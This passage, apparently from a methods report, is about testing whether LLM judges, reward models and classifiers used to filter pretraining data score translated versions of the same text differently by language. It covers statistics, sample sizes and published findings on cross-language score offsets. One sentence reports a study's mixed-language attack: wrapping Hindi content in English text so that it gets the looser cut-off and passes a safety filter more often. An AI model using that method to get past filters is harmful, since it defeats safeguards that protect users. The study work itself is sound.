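Translating the rubric raised Gemma's ratings and lowered those of the other three models on average. Some of Gemma's rise may be due to its unusually low ratings with the plain English prompt. With that prompt, it rated reference answers to questions only 2.29 on average, well below the other models, but its ratings were in the normal range under the other prompts, including some in English. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so bad translations could explain part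 of the other models' drops.

The prompt's language seems to affect the ratings' accuracy as well as their level. Mehrabi and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones for translations involving African languages. Gemma's correlation with the human ratings was 0.455 with the translated rubric and 0.406 with English instructions, while Aya's was 0.219 and 0.326, respectively.

Other studies also give mixed results on whether to translate rubrics and prompts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes exploratory checks on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with English grading rubrics. English answers to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish answers, and translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' average grade, though higher grades aren't necessarily more accurate. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for 72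 languages. Accuracy was highest with an English rubric and English reasoning, almost as high with a translated rubric and English reasoning, and lowest when both were in the language of the text. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a model labelled phrases that challenge a factual error. English instructions with example phrases in the text's own language beat fully translated prompts by up to 0.04 in F1 score for some languages.

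None of this identifies a rubric language that suits every scorer, so the main test should use the same prompt as the real filter, which will usually be in English. An English rubric matches the language of only one document in each pair, and this mismatch may cause drift. If the real filter also uses an English rubric, that drift is real and belongs in the result. The tester can then rescore a subset with a translated rubric to see how much the offset depends on the rubric's language. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) is a good model for this second test because it kept the texts in their original languages and changed only the prompt, which professionals translated and native speakers checked.

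#### Reasons and their language

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had models grade parallel answers in different languages under an English prompt. GPT-4o's grades agreed better across languages when it also gave a short explanation. Adding detailed rules for each grade usually made agreement worse. Agreement was generally higher for yes/no judgements than for grades from 1 to 5, which favours using yes/no criteria in the rubric.

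If the scorer writes out its reasons, it should do so in the same language for both versions. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, asked nine models whether the narrator of a personal story was in the wrong. They varied the language of the story and of the written reasoning separately, using English and Chinese. On stories from Reddit, changing the reasoning language moved the share of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points per model, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. A value scorer could show a similar effect, although scoring a document is a different task from judging a narrator. The tester also has to check that the model reasons in the requested language. Compliance with requests to reason in English on Chinese stories ranged from 0% to 97% and was lowest for Chinese models.

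### Scoring each version in a separate call

Putting both versions of a document in one prompt would make the scorer look more consistent than it is. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, had four models choose the better of two answers to each of 419 instructions, in English and, in a separate call, in Chinese translation. Between 11% and 14% of the choices changed with the language. Yin also placed the English and Chinese versions of the same correct answer side by side, and the models called 82% to 98% of these comparisons a tie. The two tasks differ, but the results suggest that a model can recognise two versions as equivalent when given both together and still judge them differently when given each separately. The test should score one version at a time because a pretraining filter does.

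The calls should also run in random order on the same model version. If a tester scores all the English documents in March and all the Korean ones in June, a model update in between could look like drift.

Length limits can also affect the comparison, because the same number of characters covers much more of a document in Chinese than in English. In *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia articles and their sources, GPT-4o scored 50,000 web sources, 1,000 per language, from the first 2,000 characters of each. To measure the effect of language alone, the tester should cut both versions after the same paragraph. If the real filter has a fixed limit, the tester should apply that limit in a second run.

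Some calls will return a refusal or an answer without a valid score. Li and colleagues excluded these cases, leaving between 762 and 847 of their 847 Reddit stories in each condition. A pair that lacks either score has no difference to analyse, so the tester should report it as missing, like a document that the translator refused.

### Repeated scoring of the originals

The same English document may score 3 on one run and 4 on the next. To measure this noise, the tester scores every original twice with the same prompt and settings, then compares the two sets of scores in the same way as the scores for originals and their translations. The result shows how large the differences would be if language had no effect.

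Yin made only one judgement per condition, so some of the choices that changed in Chinese might also have changed on a second English run. Without that run, we can't tell how many changed because of the language. Noise can't easily explain the whole result, though, because all four models were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate in Chinese than in English.

The scores have to be compared document by document, because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. When Anugraha and colleagues ran their models five times, one model's accuracy on a multilingual benchmark averaged 89.18%, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 percentage points. That stable average doesn't show how many individual judgements changed between runs.

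Developers often set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Reruns then give nearly the same scores, but those scores may still depend on small details of wording. Scoring a lightly reworded English version of each original would show how much of the difference between languages could come from rewording alone.

### Testing the classifier that does the filtering

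If a small classifier scores most of the corpus, the tester has to score the pairs with both the classifier and the language model that labelled its training data. The classifier may have learned any drift in the language model's labels, and it can add its own. For example, the harm classifier of Maini and colleagues uses an English embedding model, which may represent Korean text poorly even if a language model graded that text consistently.

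Suppose the language model gives average scores of 2.8 in English and 2.9 in Korean, but the classifier gives 2.8 and 2.2. A test of the language model alone would find almost no drift, even though the classifier, which does the actual filtering, scores Korean documents 0.6 lower than English ones. The developer should then check the classifier's embeddings and training data before rewriting the rubric.

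A classifier usually gives the same text the same score every time, so rerunning it shows no noise. The tester can instead train several copies on different samples of the labels and compare their scores. A classifier's predictions also tend to cluster closer to the average than the language model's scores it learned from, so the same offset can have different consequences for each. If the language model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the classifier's have one of 0.8, an offset of 0.20 is a sixth of a standard deviation for the language model and a quarter for the classifier. The statistics should use the classifier's unrounded predictions, because rounding 2.4 and 1.6 to 2 would hide a drift of 0.8 points.

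### Six statistics for the total score

Suppose a scorer rates both versions of each document in 400 pairs from 0 to 5. The English versions average 2.80, and the versions in another language, B, average 3.15. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. For each pair, d is the score in language B minus the score in English, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.90. Before scoring, the tester set an equivalence margin of 0.20, the largest average difference they would treat as harmless.

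In the table, SD is the standard deviation, SE is the standard error of the offset, n is the number of pairs and m is the margin.

| Statistic | Formula | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired difference (offset) | sum of d ÷ n | How far does the average score move? | 0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | offset ± 1.96 × SE, where SE = SD of d ÷ √n | How precisely do the data fix the offset? | 0.26 to 0.44 |
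| Spread of the differences | √(sum of (d − offset)² ÷ (n − 1)) | How much do the differences vary between documents? | 0.90 |
| Correlation | covariance of the two scores ÷ (SD in English × SD in B) | Do documents keep their relative positions? | 0.72 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | SD in B ÷ SD in English | Are the scores equally spread out? | 1.00 |
| Equivalence test | (m + offset) ÷ SE and (m − offset) ÷ SE, both above 1.65 | Is the offset demonstrably smaller than the margin? | 12.2 and −3.3, so no |

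The standard error is 0.90 ÷ √400 = 0.045, so the confidence interval extends 0.088 on each side of 0.35. Even its lower end, 0.26, is above the margin of 0.20, so we can conclude that the offset is too large.

The formula for the standard error assumes a random sample of independent documents. Several pages from one website give less information than the same number from different sites. Sampling extra documents near the cut-off helps measure drift there, but makes the estimate for the whole corpus less precise. Weighting the 1,000 pairs described earlier to match the corpus gives a standard error of 0.044, assuming a standard deviation of 0.90 in every band. A random sample of about 430 pairs would be as precise.

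#### Separating noise from document-specific drift

A spread of 0.90 seems large, but part of it is noise. In the example, the differences between the two runs on the English originals have a standard deviation of 0.50. Independent sources of variation add up as variances, which are squared standard deviations. If noise is the same in both languages, then:

variance of document-specific drift = 0.90² − 0.50² = 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56

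Document-specific drift is the drift that varies between documents once noise is removed. Its standard deviation is √0.56, or 0.75. If this drift follows a bell curve around the offset of 0.35, about a third of the documents score lower in language B, even though the average is higher. Subtracting 0.35 from every score in B would correct the average but leave these differences in place.

Scoring the language B versions twice as well is an easy way to check the assumption of equal noise. If the differences between their two runs had a standard deviation of 0.70, the noise in the comparison between languages would have a variance of (0.25 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.37. The document-specific part would then have a variance of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.66.

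The experiment on moral verdicts shows why an average shift can't replace the spread. In most of the models Li and colleagues tested, changing the story's language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language, or more. But changing the story's language moved the overall share of guilty verdicts only half as far, because more of the flips cancelled out.

#### What the correlation adds

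The correlation follows from the standard deviations:

0.81 = 1.44 + 1.44 − 2 × correlation × 1.44, so correlation = 0.72

The same calculation for the two English runs, with 0.25 in place of 0.81, gives 0.91. The scorer's results vary between runs, so 0.72 should be compared with 0.91 rather than 1. Dividing 0.72 by 0.91 gives 0.79, an estimate of what the correlation between languages would be without noise.

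A correlation doesn't show whether scores are higher on average in one language than in another, so a report needs both the correlation and the average difference. Li and colleagues give both for scores of moral content in their translated stories, with correlations of at least 0.83 and average differences below 0.025 standard deviations.

Some studies instead use Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is less suitable here because it can be low when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose a judge marks 97% of answers correct in each of two languages and gives the same verdict on 95% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce agreement on 94.2% of the pairs, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.14. Fu and Liu found that GPT-3.5 had 97.7% accuracy but a kappa of 0.14 on one set of questions. Mehrabi and colleagues also note that kappa falls towards zero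 on reference answers despite substantial raw agreement.

### Why a slope of 0.72 does not show a compressed scale

A tester might also fit a straight line that predicts the language B score from the English score. Its slope is:

slope = correlation × (SD in B ÷ SD in English) = 0.72 × (1.2 ÷ 1.2) = 0.72

Two runs on the English originals give a slope of 0.91, even though the language, scorer and documents were the same. This is the same fall towards the average that happens when a tester picks documents for their high scores. It may therefore explain part of the slope of 0.72 between English and B, which would also fall below 1 if the criteria had smaller loadings in B.

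Document-specific drift also lowers the slope. Some documents score high because of features that raise the score only in English, so their translations score closer to the average. Noise lowers the slope from 1 to 0.91 in the English reruns. Without noise, the slope between languages would be 0.79, and document-specific drift can account for the remaining gap from 1.

The slope for predicting English from B is also 0.72, so the same reasoning would imply that English is compressed relative to B. Two scales can't each be compressed relative to the other, so the reasoning is wrong. The standard deviations are equal, so there is no sign of compression in either direction.

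But equal standard deviations don't completely rule out compression. The scorer could respond less to value content in B and make more language-specific errors, which would bring the total spread back up to 1.2. A better test groups the documents without using the scores under test. Suppose readers sort the pairs into 200 with high value content and 200 with low value content. If the groups' average scores differ by 1.6 points in both languages, the scale isn't compressed. A gap of 1.6 points in English but 1.15 in B would be evidence of compression.

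### Why a non-significant difference does not prove invariance

The usual significance test assumes the offset is exactly zero and checks whether the data contradict that. With too little data, the test may miss a real offset. Suppose a tester scores only 25 pairs and finds an offset of 0.30, with differences that again have a standard deviation of 0.90. The 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.67. It includes zero, so the offset isn't significant, but the true offset could be three times the margin.

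Large studies have the opposite problem, because an offset can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 10,000 pairs, an offset of 0.03 has an interval of about 0.01 to 0.05, which excludes zero but lies well within a margin of 0.20.

An equivalence test assumes that the offset is at least as large as the margin unless the data show otherwise. The tester runs two one-sided tests, one against an offset of −0.20 or lower and one against an offset of 0.20 or higher. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

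With 400 pairs and the same spread, the 90% interval extends 0.074 on each side of the measured offset, so the scorer passes if that offset is between about −0.126 and 0.126. If the interval crosses the margin, as 0.12 to 0.27 does, the result is inconclusive and more pairs are needed.

The tester must choose the margin before looking at the scores, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough for almost any result to pass. The choice should depend on how many documents an offset as large as the margin would push across the filter's cut-off. A margin borrowed from another scorer could be far too loose if many documents lie close to the cut-off.

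Passing also proves less than measurement invariance. If half the documents gained a point in translation and half lost one, the offset would be zero and the scorer could pass with enough pairs, but the spread of the differences would reveal the problem. Individual criteria can also drift even when the total doesn't, because opposite shifts can cancel out.

#### How many pairs the test needs

For a 95% interval that extends a distance h on each side, the required number of pairs is:

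n = (1.96 × SD of d ÷ h)²

To estimate the offset to within 0.05 in the example, the tester needs (1.96 × 0.90 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,245 pairs. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs.

Scoring each version several times and averaging helps less, because it reduces only the noise. With five runs per version, the variance of the differences falls from 0.81 to 0.56 + 0.25 ÷ 5 = 0.61. The tester would still need about 938 pairs, and scoring calls would rise from 2,490 to 9,380. Adding pairs is usually a better use of the budget unless translation and checking cost much more than scoring.

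A developer who needs every language to pass should plan for more than the minimum number of pairs. With 400 pairs and a true offset of 0.05, well inside the margin, a language passes about 95% of the time. If 30 languages all have that offset and their results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is about one in four.

### The Language Consistency Index

*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative measure, designed for language-model judges and reward models, that summarises a judge's consistency across many languages in one number. The test uses human-translated reading-comprehension exercises in 122 languages. For each exercise, the researchers made a bad version by mixing passages, questions and answers from different exercises, in the same way in every language. They used 50 examples per language.

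The Language Consistency Index starts from the gap between the average scores of the good and bad versions in each language:

LCI = average over languages of (gap in that language ÷ largest gap in any language)

A judge that separates good texts from bad equally well in every language gets an index of 1. The researchers designed the index after noticing that judges tended to score good texts lower and bad texts higher in low-resource languages than in other languages. The proprietary models they tested scored around 0.8 or above, while the open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6.

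For a value scorer, the index would detect compression. Suppose documents with high-value content average 4.0 in English and those with low-value content average 1.5, while the averages in language B are 3.5 and 2.0. The gaps are 2.5 and 1.5, so the index is (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8. Because the researchers constructed the bad texts instead of choosing texts that had scored badly, the gap also avoids the misleading effect of a regression slope.

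However, a uniform offset cancels out of the index. If language B averages 4.5 and 2.0, every document scores half a point more than in English. Both gaps are still 2.5, so the index is a perfect 1, but a filter with one cut-off for all languages would favour language B.

The index has two other weaknesses. If a judge could not tell good from bad in one of the 122 languages, its index would fall by less than 0.01. Dividing by the largest gap also makes the index sensitive to noise, because the largest of 122 estimates is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose the true gap is 2.5 in every language and the estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.14. The largest estimated gap would then typically be around 2.9, and a perfectly consistent judge would get an index of about 0.87.

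For a multilingual filter, the index can therefore supplement the offset but not replace it. Reporting each language's gap from English with a confidence interval keeps the useful part of the index and shows which languages have a problem.

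## What tests on parallel texts have found

Researchers have compared how language-model judges, reward models and a toxicity classifier score parallel texts, but apparently no one has done this for value scores on documents. Most of the texts are short, such as chatbot and exam answers. The same content can score quite differently in two languages, but the studies conflict on which languages score higher.

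### Chatbot answers in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the one described above. Eight scorers rated the same chatbot answers in English and 22 other languages. Four were prompted judges, which gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which read the user's request and the answer and return a single number without using a written rubric.

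The data include a better and a worse answer to each request, but the researchers scored only the worse answers. They left out the better ones because their scores bunch together at the top of the scale. Each language had 100 answers in each of four categories: ordinary chat, chat with deliberately tricky answers (Chat-Hard), reasoning and safety.

The judges' average score ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. On average, the reward models scored English lowest and Greek highest. The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight scorers. The table shows how far each judge's average in each of six languages was above or below its average in English.

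| Language | Aya Expanse 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | M-Prometheus 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +0.49 | +0.60 | +0.48 | +0.26 |
| Greek | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Hebrew | +0.16 | +0.27 | +0.56 | −0.21 |
| Arabic | +0.22 | +0.36 | +0.32 | −0.35 |
| Indonesian | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.18 | −0.39 |
| Italian | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.41 |

M-Prometheus is an exception to the bias that the paper describes as consistent across scorers. It rated English higher than 19 of the other 22 languages, although it is the only one of the four judges trained specifically to grade text in many languages. Even scorers biased in the same direction can differ in the size of the bias for each language. Two reward models built on the same Llama model had language averages that correlated at 0.59, and some other pairs of scorers had correlations near zero. A developer therefore can't correct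 one scorer with offsets measured on another.

The title refers to a link between a language's average score and its resource level, which the researchers estimated from the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. For the reward models, the rank correlation between this share and the average score was −0.81, where −1 would mean the order is exactly reversed. The link was weaker for the judges. However, the paper classes 17 of its 23 languages as high-resource, six as medium and none as low. Its "lower-resource" languages are ones like Greek and Hebrew, so the result may not extend to Swahili or Yoruba.

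The judges' results also mix the effect of the answer's language with that of the instructions' language, because each judge received its instructions in the language of the answer. Mehrabi and colleagues found that translating the instructions can change ratings by itself. The reward models had no grading instructions, so translated instructions can't explain the shifts in their scores.

#### Who translated the answers

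Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built the *M-RewardBench* dataset by translating an English benchmark with Google Translate. They had people evaluate the translations and removed items whose prompts contained several translation errors or concepts specific to English. Zhou, Resck and colleagues state that professional human translators produced all the non-English versions, but the account by Gureja, Miranda and colleagues is more reliable because they made the translations.

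English is the only language in the test with original text, so its low scores could partly be a translated-text effect, in which a text scores differently because it is a translation. That effect can't so easily explain why Hindi scored higher than Italian, because both are machine translations, though one may be better than the other.

Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better answer in a sample of pairs. The speakers agreed with the English labels in 80–87% of cases before the cleaning and 94–98% after it. This shows that the better answer was usually still better after translation, but the worse answer may have become more or less bad. If the translator turned an insult into a mild rebuke, readers would probably still prefer the other answer, but the rebuke might deserve a higher score than the insult.

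### Why pairwise accuracy misses an offset

Developers usually check reward models by their pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Like AUC, this measure depends only on which score is higher, so an offset that raises both scores equally doesn't change it, even if both cross a filter's cut-off. Zhou, Resck and colleagues give an example from one reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B. A user asks, "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better answer challenges the premise, and the worse one accepts it. The model ranked the answers correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the same cut-off removed the English version and kept the Ukrainian one.

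To measure how often this matters, the researchers set one cut-off for all languages at the median score for each model and category. They then compared each language's acceptance rate, which is the share of its answers that scored above the cut-off. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the languages with the highest and lowest rates, before and after the researchers subtracted each language's offset.

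| Category | Gap with raw scores | Gap after subtracting offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

The paper presents 43 points as the largest gap, but the table's figures appear to be averages over the four reward models, and some individual models have larger gaps. Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of the English safety answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, a gap of 44 points, although its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

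The scorers' pairwise accuracy, averaged over chat and safety, ranged from 80% to 91%, so the paper's statement that they exceed 90% is too general. One reward model's accuracy fell from 97% on English chat to 56% on Hebrew, a problem that an accuracy check would have exposed. But acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points between languages even where accuracy was above 95%.

The gaps can be this large even though language explains little of the variation between individual answers, from 0.7% to 16.5% of the variance in scores across the 16 combinations of reward model and category. If language explained 4%, the standard deviation of the language averages would be 0.2 times that of the scores. Among 23 languages, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about four times that, or 0.8 standard deviations of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a median cut-off would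 then accept about 66% of answers in the highest-scoring language and 34% in the lowest. A developer who looked only at the share of variance explained could easily dismiss this difference as minor.

#### Two further judges

The researchers repeated the test on safety and Chat-Hard with GPT-4.1-mini and with Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap between the highest and lowest language averages was 0.63 points on safety and 0.55 on Chat-Hard. For Qwen3-32B, it was 1.28 and 0.71. Acceptance rates differed by 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B. In all four tests, Hindi was among the three highest-scoring languages and English was among the three lowest.

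Both judges are smaller models from 2025, although the paper calls them frontier judges. The results show that the shift isn't limited to the first eight scorers, but they don't show whether it persists in the strongest current models.

### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

One might expect a model to give lower scores in languages that it handles less well. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that the opposite happens because a model is less certain what good writing looks like in those languages and therefore applies a looser standard. They describe a score as a sum of four parts:

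score = content + β × NLL + language offset + noise

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the answer is according to the language model on which the reward model is built. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each successive token, with the sign reversed. The coefficient β is the change in score per unit of NLL. In the average over the four reward models, languages whose answers had a higher NLL also had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlations for the individual models were lower, from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest was not statistically significant.

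With this measure, a text split into more tokens gets a larger sum. For one Llama-based model, the average sum was 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew, but the average per token was nearly the same, 33.5 and 34.0. The difference in the sums therefore comes almost entirely from the number of tokens. A reward model that scores longer answers higher could produce the same correlation.

The researchers argue that dividing by the number of tokens would hide the uncertainty, because text in unfamiliar languages is both harder to predict and split into more tokens. But the values per token also look wrong. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average only about 12 per token, so a working model should score well below that.

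Other measures in the paper don't use token probabilities and support the idea better. One of the reward models, URM, rates five attributes of an answer. It gave higher scores in languages where those ratings differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The researchers also had two of the prompted judges write five verdicts on each answer and measured how much the verdicts differed in meaning, which gave correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. But languages differ in many ways at once, including script, token count and translation quality, so these correlations don't show that uncertainty causes the higher scores.

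Comparisons within a single language are also hard to reconcile with that explanation. If surprise raised scores, the more surprising answers should score higher there too. On Chat-Hard, one reward model did score them higher in all 23 languages, but URM scored them lower in all 23. Language also explained variation in scores that NLL did not in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. Uncertainty may be part of the cause, but a language-specific shift remains unexplained.

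### What subtracting an offset leaves behind

The offsets in this test are each language's average score minus the average over all languages. Subtracting them cut the acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average. The paper reports an average reduction of 60.9% over the 16 combinations. It also reports that the correction removed 100% of the differences between language averages, but subtracting these offsets makes the averages equal by definition.

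The researchers appear to have estimated and tested the offsets on the same answers, so the correction would probably work less well on new ones. But part of the remaining gap may be chance. If each language changed the decision on a random 10 of the 100 answers, with changes equally likely in either direction, each acceptance rate would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the highest and lowest of 23 rates would typically be about 12 points apart.

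No single offset can remove two other differences. Scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, with a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. A language can also raise the scores of some answers and lower those of others. After the correction, 81.2% of the variance came from differences between answers that all the languages shared, and the other 18.8% came from the interaction between language and answer. This interaction is the same as the document-specific drift in the example with 400 pairs. It probably includes translation errors, but not variation between runs, since a reward model normally gives the same text the same score.

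These shares imply a correlation of about 0.8 between scores in two languages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a median cut-off would accept half the answers in each language but give opposite decisions on the two versions of about one answer in five. Equal acceptance rates therefore don't mean that a filter accepts the same content in each language.

Subtracting an offset also requires knowing a text's language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a common language detector labelled 44% of these mixed texts as English. One reward model's median score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. With the lower English cut-off, 75% of the mislabelled texts passed instead of 50%. The researchers present this as an attack on safety filters, but ordinary web pages also mix languages.

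### Agreement across 25 languages

Fu and Liu tested a wider range of tasks with five prompted judges. The texts were reference answers to reading-comprehension questions and maths problems, and reference translations, summaries and dialogue replies. The five collections together cover 25 languages, but the dialogue set has only four. Since all the answers were correct, an ideal judge would have approved them all in every language.

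The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the averages in the paper's results are 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was the most consistent, averaging 0.34 for yes/no verdicts and 0.23 for grades.

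As with GPT-3.5, kappa can be low even when verdicts usually match, if the judge approves nearly everything. GPT-4o had a higher kappa on summaries (0.54) than on reading comprehension (0.37), but it approved 66% of the summaries and 92% of the reading answers. Together, these figures imply that its verdicts in two languages matched about 79% of the time on summaries and 91% of the time on reading comprehension.

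Some of the results are poor by either measure. Aya Expanse approved 56% of the maths answers, with a kappa of 0.19. Its verdicts in two languages therefore matched about 60% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Agreement with English verdicts was generally higher for European languages than for low-resource ones. On the maths problems, one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002.

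Larger models weren't reliably more consistent across languages. Fu and Liu also tested a majority vote of three open models. The vote was usually more consistent than the least consistent of the three, but it was more consistent than the best of them in only two of ten comparisons, both with yes/no verdicts. A developer who can measure each judge's consistency may do better to use the most consistent judge alone.

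### Chatbot rankings in related languages

Grammar and tone might survive a change of language to different degrees. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* addresses this with customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six models wrote them separately in each language, and GPT-5-mini graded them. The researchers then checked whether the six models came in the same order in each language. They used Kendall's tau:

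tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

For grammar, readability and fluency, tau was 0.70 or higher. For coherence (whether the conversation made sense as a whole), tau was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The paper concludes that a judge's assessment of coherence doesn't carry over from one language to another.

The average coherence scores in the same paper don't support this conclusion, because they rank the six models in almost the same order in all three languages. Between Estonian and Hungarian, 13 of the 15 pairs of models are in the same order, one pair is tied in Hungarian, and one is reversed, which gives a tau of 0.8. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its claim about coherence needs checking before anyone applies it to a value rubric.

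In the same study, three native Estonian speakers marked 100 conversations as coherent or not, and their kappa was 0.385. Since even people reading the same language can have a low kappa on a question about meaning, a judge's low kappa across languages may partly reflect how hard the question is.

### Choosing between answers in two languages

The tests so far used scores given to one text at a time. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead asked seven judges to choose between two answers to an exam question. The 11,478 questions were in English and in professional translations into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. In one experiment, the correct answer was in English and the wrong one in another language, or the reverse. The judges' prompt included an instruction to ignore the language of the answers.

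The researchers measured each judge's preference for English as follows:

English preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 80% when it is in Korean. Its English preference is the difference, 10 points. It chooses the English answer in 55% of comparisons, where an unbiased judge would choose it in 50%.

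Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still preferred English answers in almost all cases, but M-Prometheus almost always preferred answers in the language of the question. The judges tended to favour text that was more predictable to their own model, but this tendency was fairly weak and explained only part of the language preference, least of all for languages such as Yoruba.

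Yin found no such preference for English over Chinese. When the four judges didn't call a tie between the English and Chinese versions of a correct answer, they all picked the Chinese one more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%. Judges may prefer English when they must choose between a right and a wrong answer, but not when they can call a tie. Chinese is also one of the best-resourced languages, so we can infer little about Swahili from this result.

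In Yin's data, switching from English to Chinese changed 14.2% of Claude Haiku's choices and 11.1% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Reversing the order of the two English answers changed 13.6% and 9.3%. For these judges, switching languages had only a slightly larger effect than reversing the answers. High accuracy in English also did not guarantee the same choices in Chinese. On the most natural set of questions, the four judges averaged 92.7% accuracy in English, but 12.9% of their choices changed in Chinese.

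### How both preferences can hold

A single model can show both of the seemingly opposite patterns reported in the two Zhou studies. When Aya Expanse scored one answer at a time, English had the lowest average of the 23 languages. When it chose between two answers, it usually preferred the English one. M-Prometheus showed nearly the reverse. It scored English above most other languages, but chose the non-English answer when the question was in the same language as that answer. The tasks and prompts differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model's single-text scores can't be predicted from its choices between languages.

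A standard that changes with the language could explain Aya's results. Suppose a judge misses some of the detail in a Hindi answer and estimates its quality at 3.0, compared with 3.4 for the English version. If the judge's standard is 2.5 for Hindi answers and 3.3 for English ones, the Hindi answer exceeds its standard by more and gets the higher score. When the judge compares the two answers directly, it rates the English one higher. This explanation fits the looser standard that Zhou, Resck and colleagues propose, but nobody has tested it directly.

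Compression offers another explanation. If a scorer misses more faults and strengths in one language, it will score bad answers too high and good ones too low, as Son and colleagues found in low-resource languages. This would also explain why single-text studies conflict. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give lower scores in lower-resource languages. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, whereas the study that found higher scores used only the worse answer from each pair.

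The reward models' results in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* are consistent with compression. On the paper's normalised scale, the English average was below the average of the other languages by 0.97 on Chat-Hard and 0.77 on safety, but by only 0.28 on ordinary chat and 0.23 on reasoning. A scorer that detects faults best in English would show its largest gaps on Chat-Hard and safety, where faults are often subtle or concern harm. Scores were also more spread out in English than in any other language. Scoring the better answers as well would test this explanation, because they should score lower outside English under compression but higher under a uniform offset.

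According to Zhou, Resck and colleagues, Nogara and colleagues reported in 2024 that Perspective API, a classifier that rates comments for toxicity, would lead a moderator to remove about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. German is a high-resource language, so a lack of German text is an unlikely cause. The translator may have softened some of the insults in the English versions.

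### What carries over to value scores

These shifts are large enough to justify testing a value scorer, but its scores may shift in a different direction. A reward model may rate a fluent answer highly by default and subtract points for any faults it detects. A value rubric like the one with five yes/no criteria instead adds points for the good values that the scorer finds. If the scorer misses half of the relevant passages in Greek, Greek documents will score lower than their English versions.

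The harm classifier of Maini and colleagues raises a document's score when it detects harmful content. If it misses some of that content in Greek, Greek documents will look safer than they are, and a filter could keep too many harmful ones. Under a value rubric, the same weakness in Greek could instead make a filter reject too many good documents.

Documents are also much longer than most of the texts in these studies, which could change the effect in either direction. A long essay may express the same value in several places, so a scorer that misses one passage can still give the point. But it may also contain quotations, irony and opposing views, so the scorer has to work out which views the author endorses.

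## Testing each criterion for different behaviour by language

A document can keep the same total score in translation even if the scorer scores two criteria differently. Suppose an essay tells employees to report a dishonest manager even if the manager orders them to stay quiet. In English, the scorer gives it the point for honesty but not the point for respect for legitimate authority. In language B, the scorer does the reverse, so the total is the same.

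If criteria often differ between languages in opposite directions, a filter will select different content in each language even though the average total stays the same. Suppose the authority criterion passes 22 percentage points more documents in language B than in English, and the honesty criterion passes 22 points fewer. The offset in the average total is then zero and the scorer can pass an equivalence test, but the filter will keep more documents that praise deference and fewer that praise honesty in B than in English.

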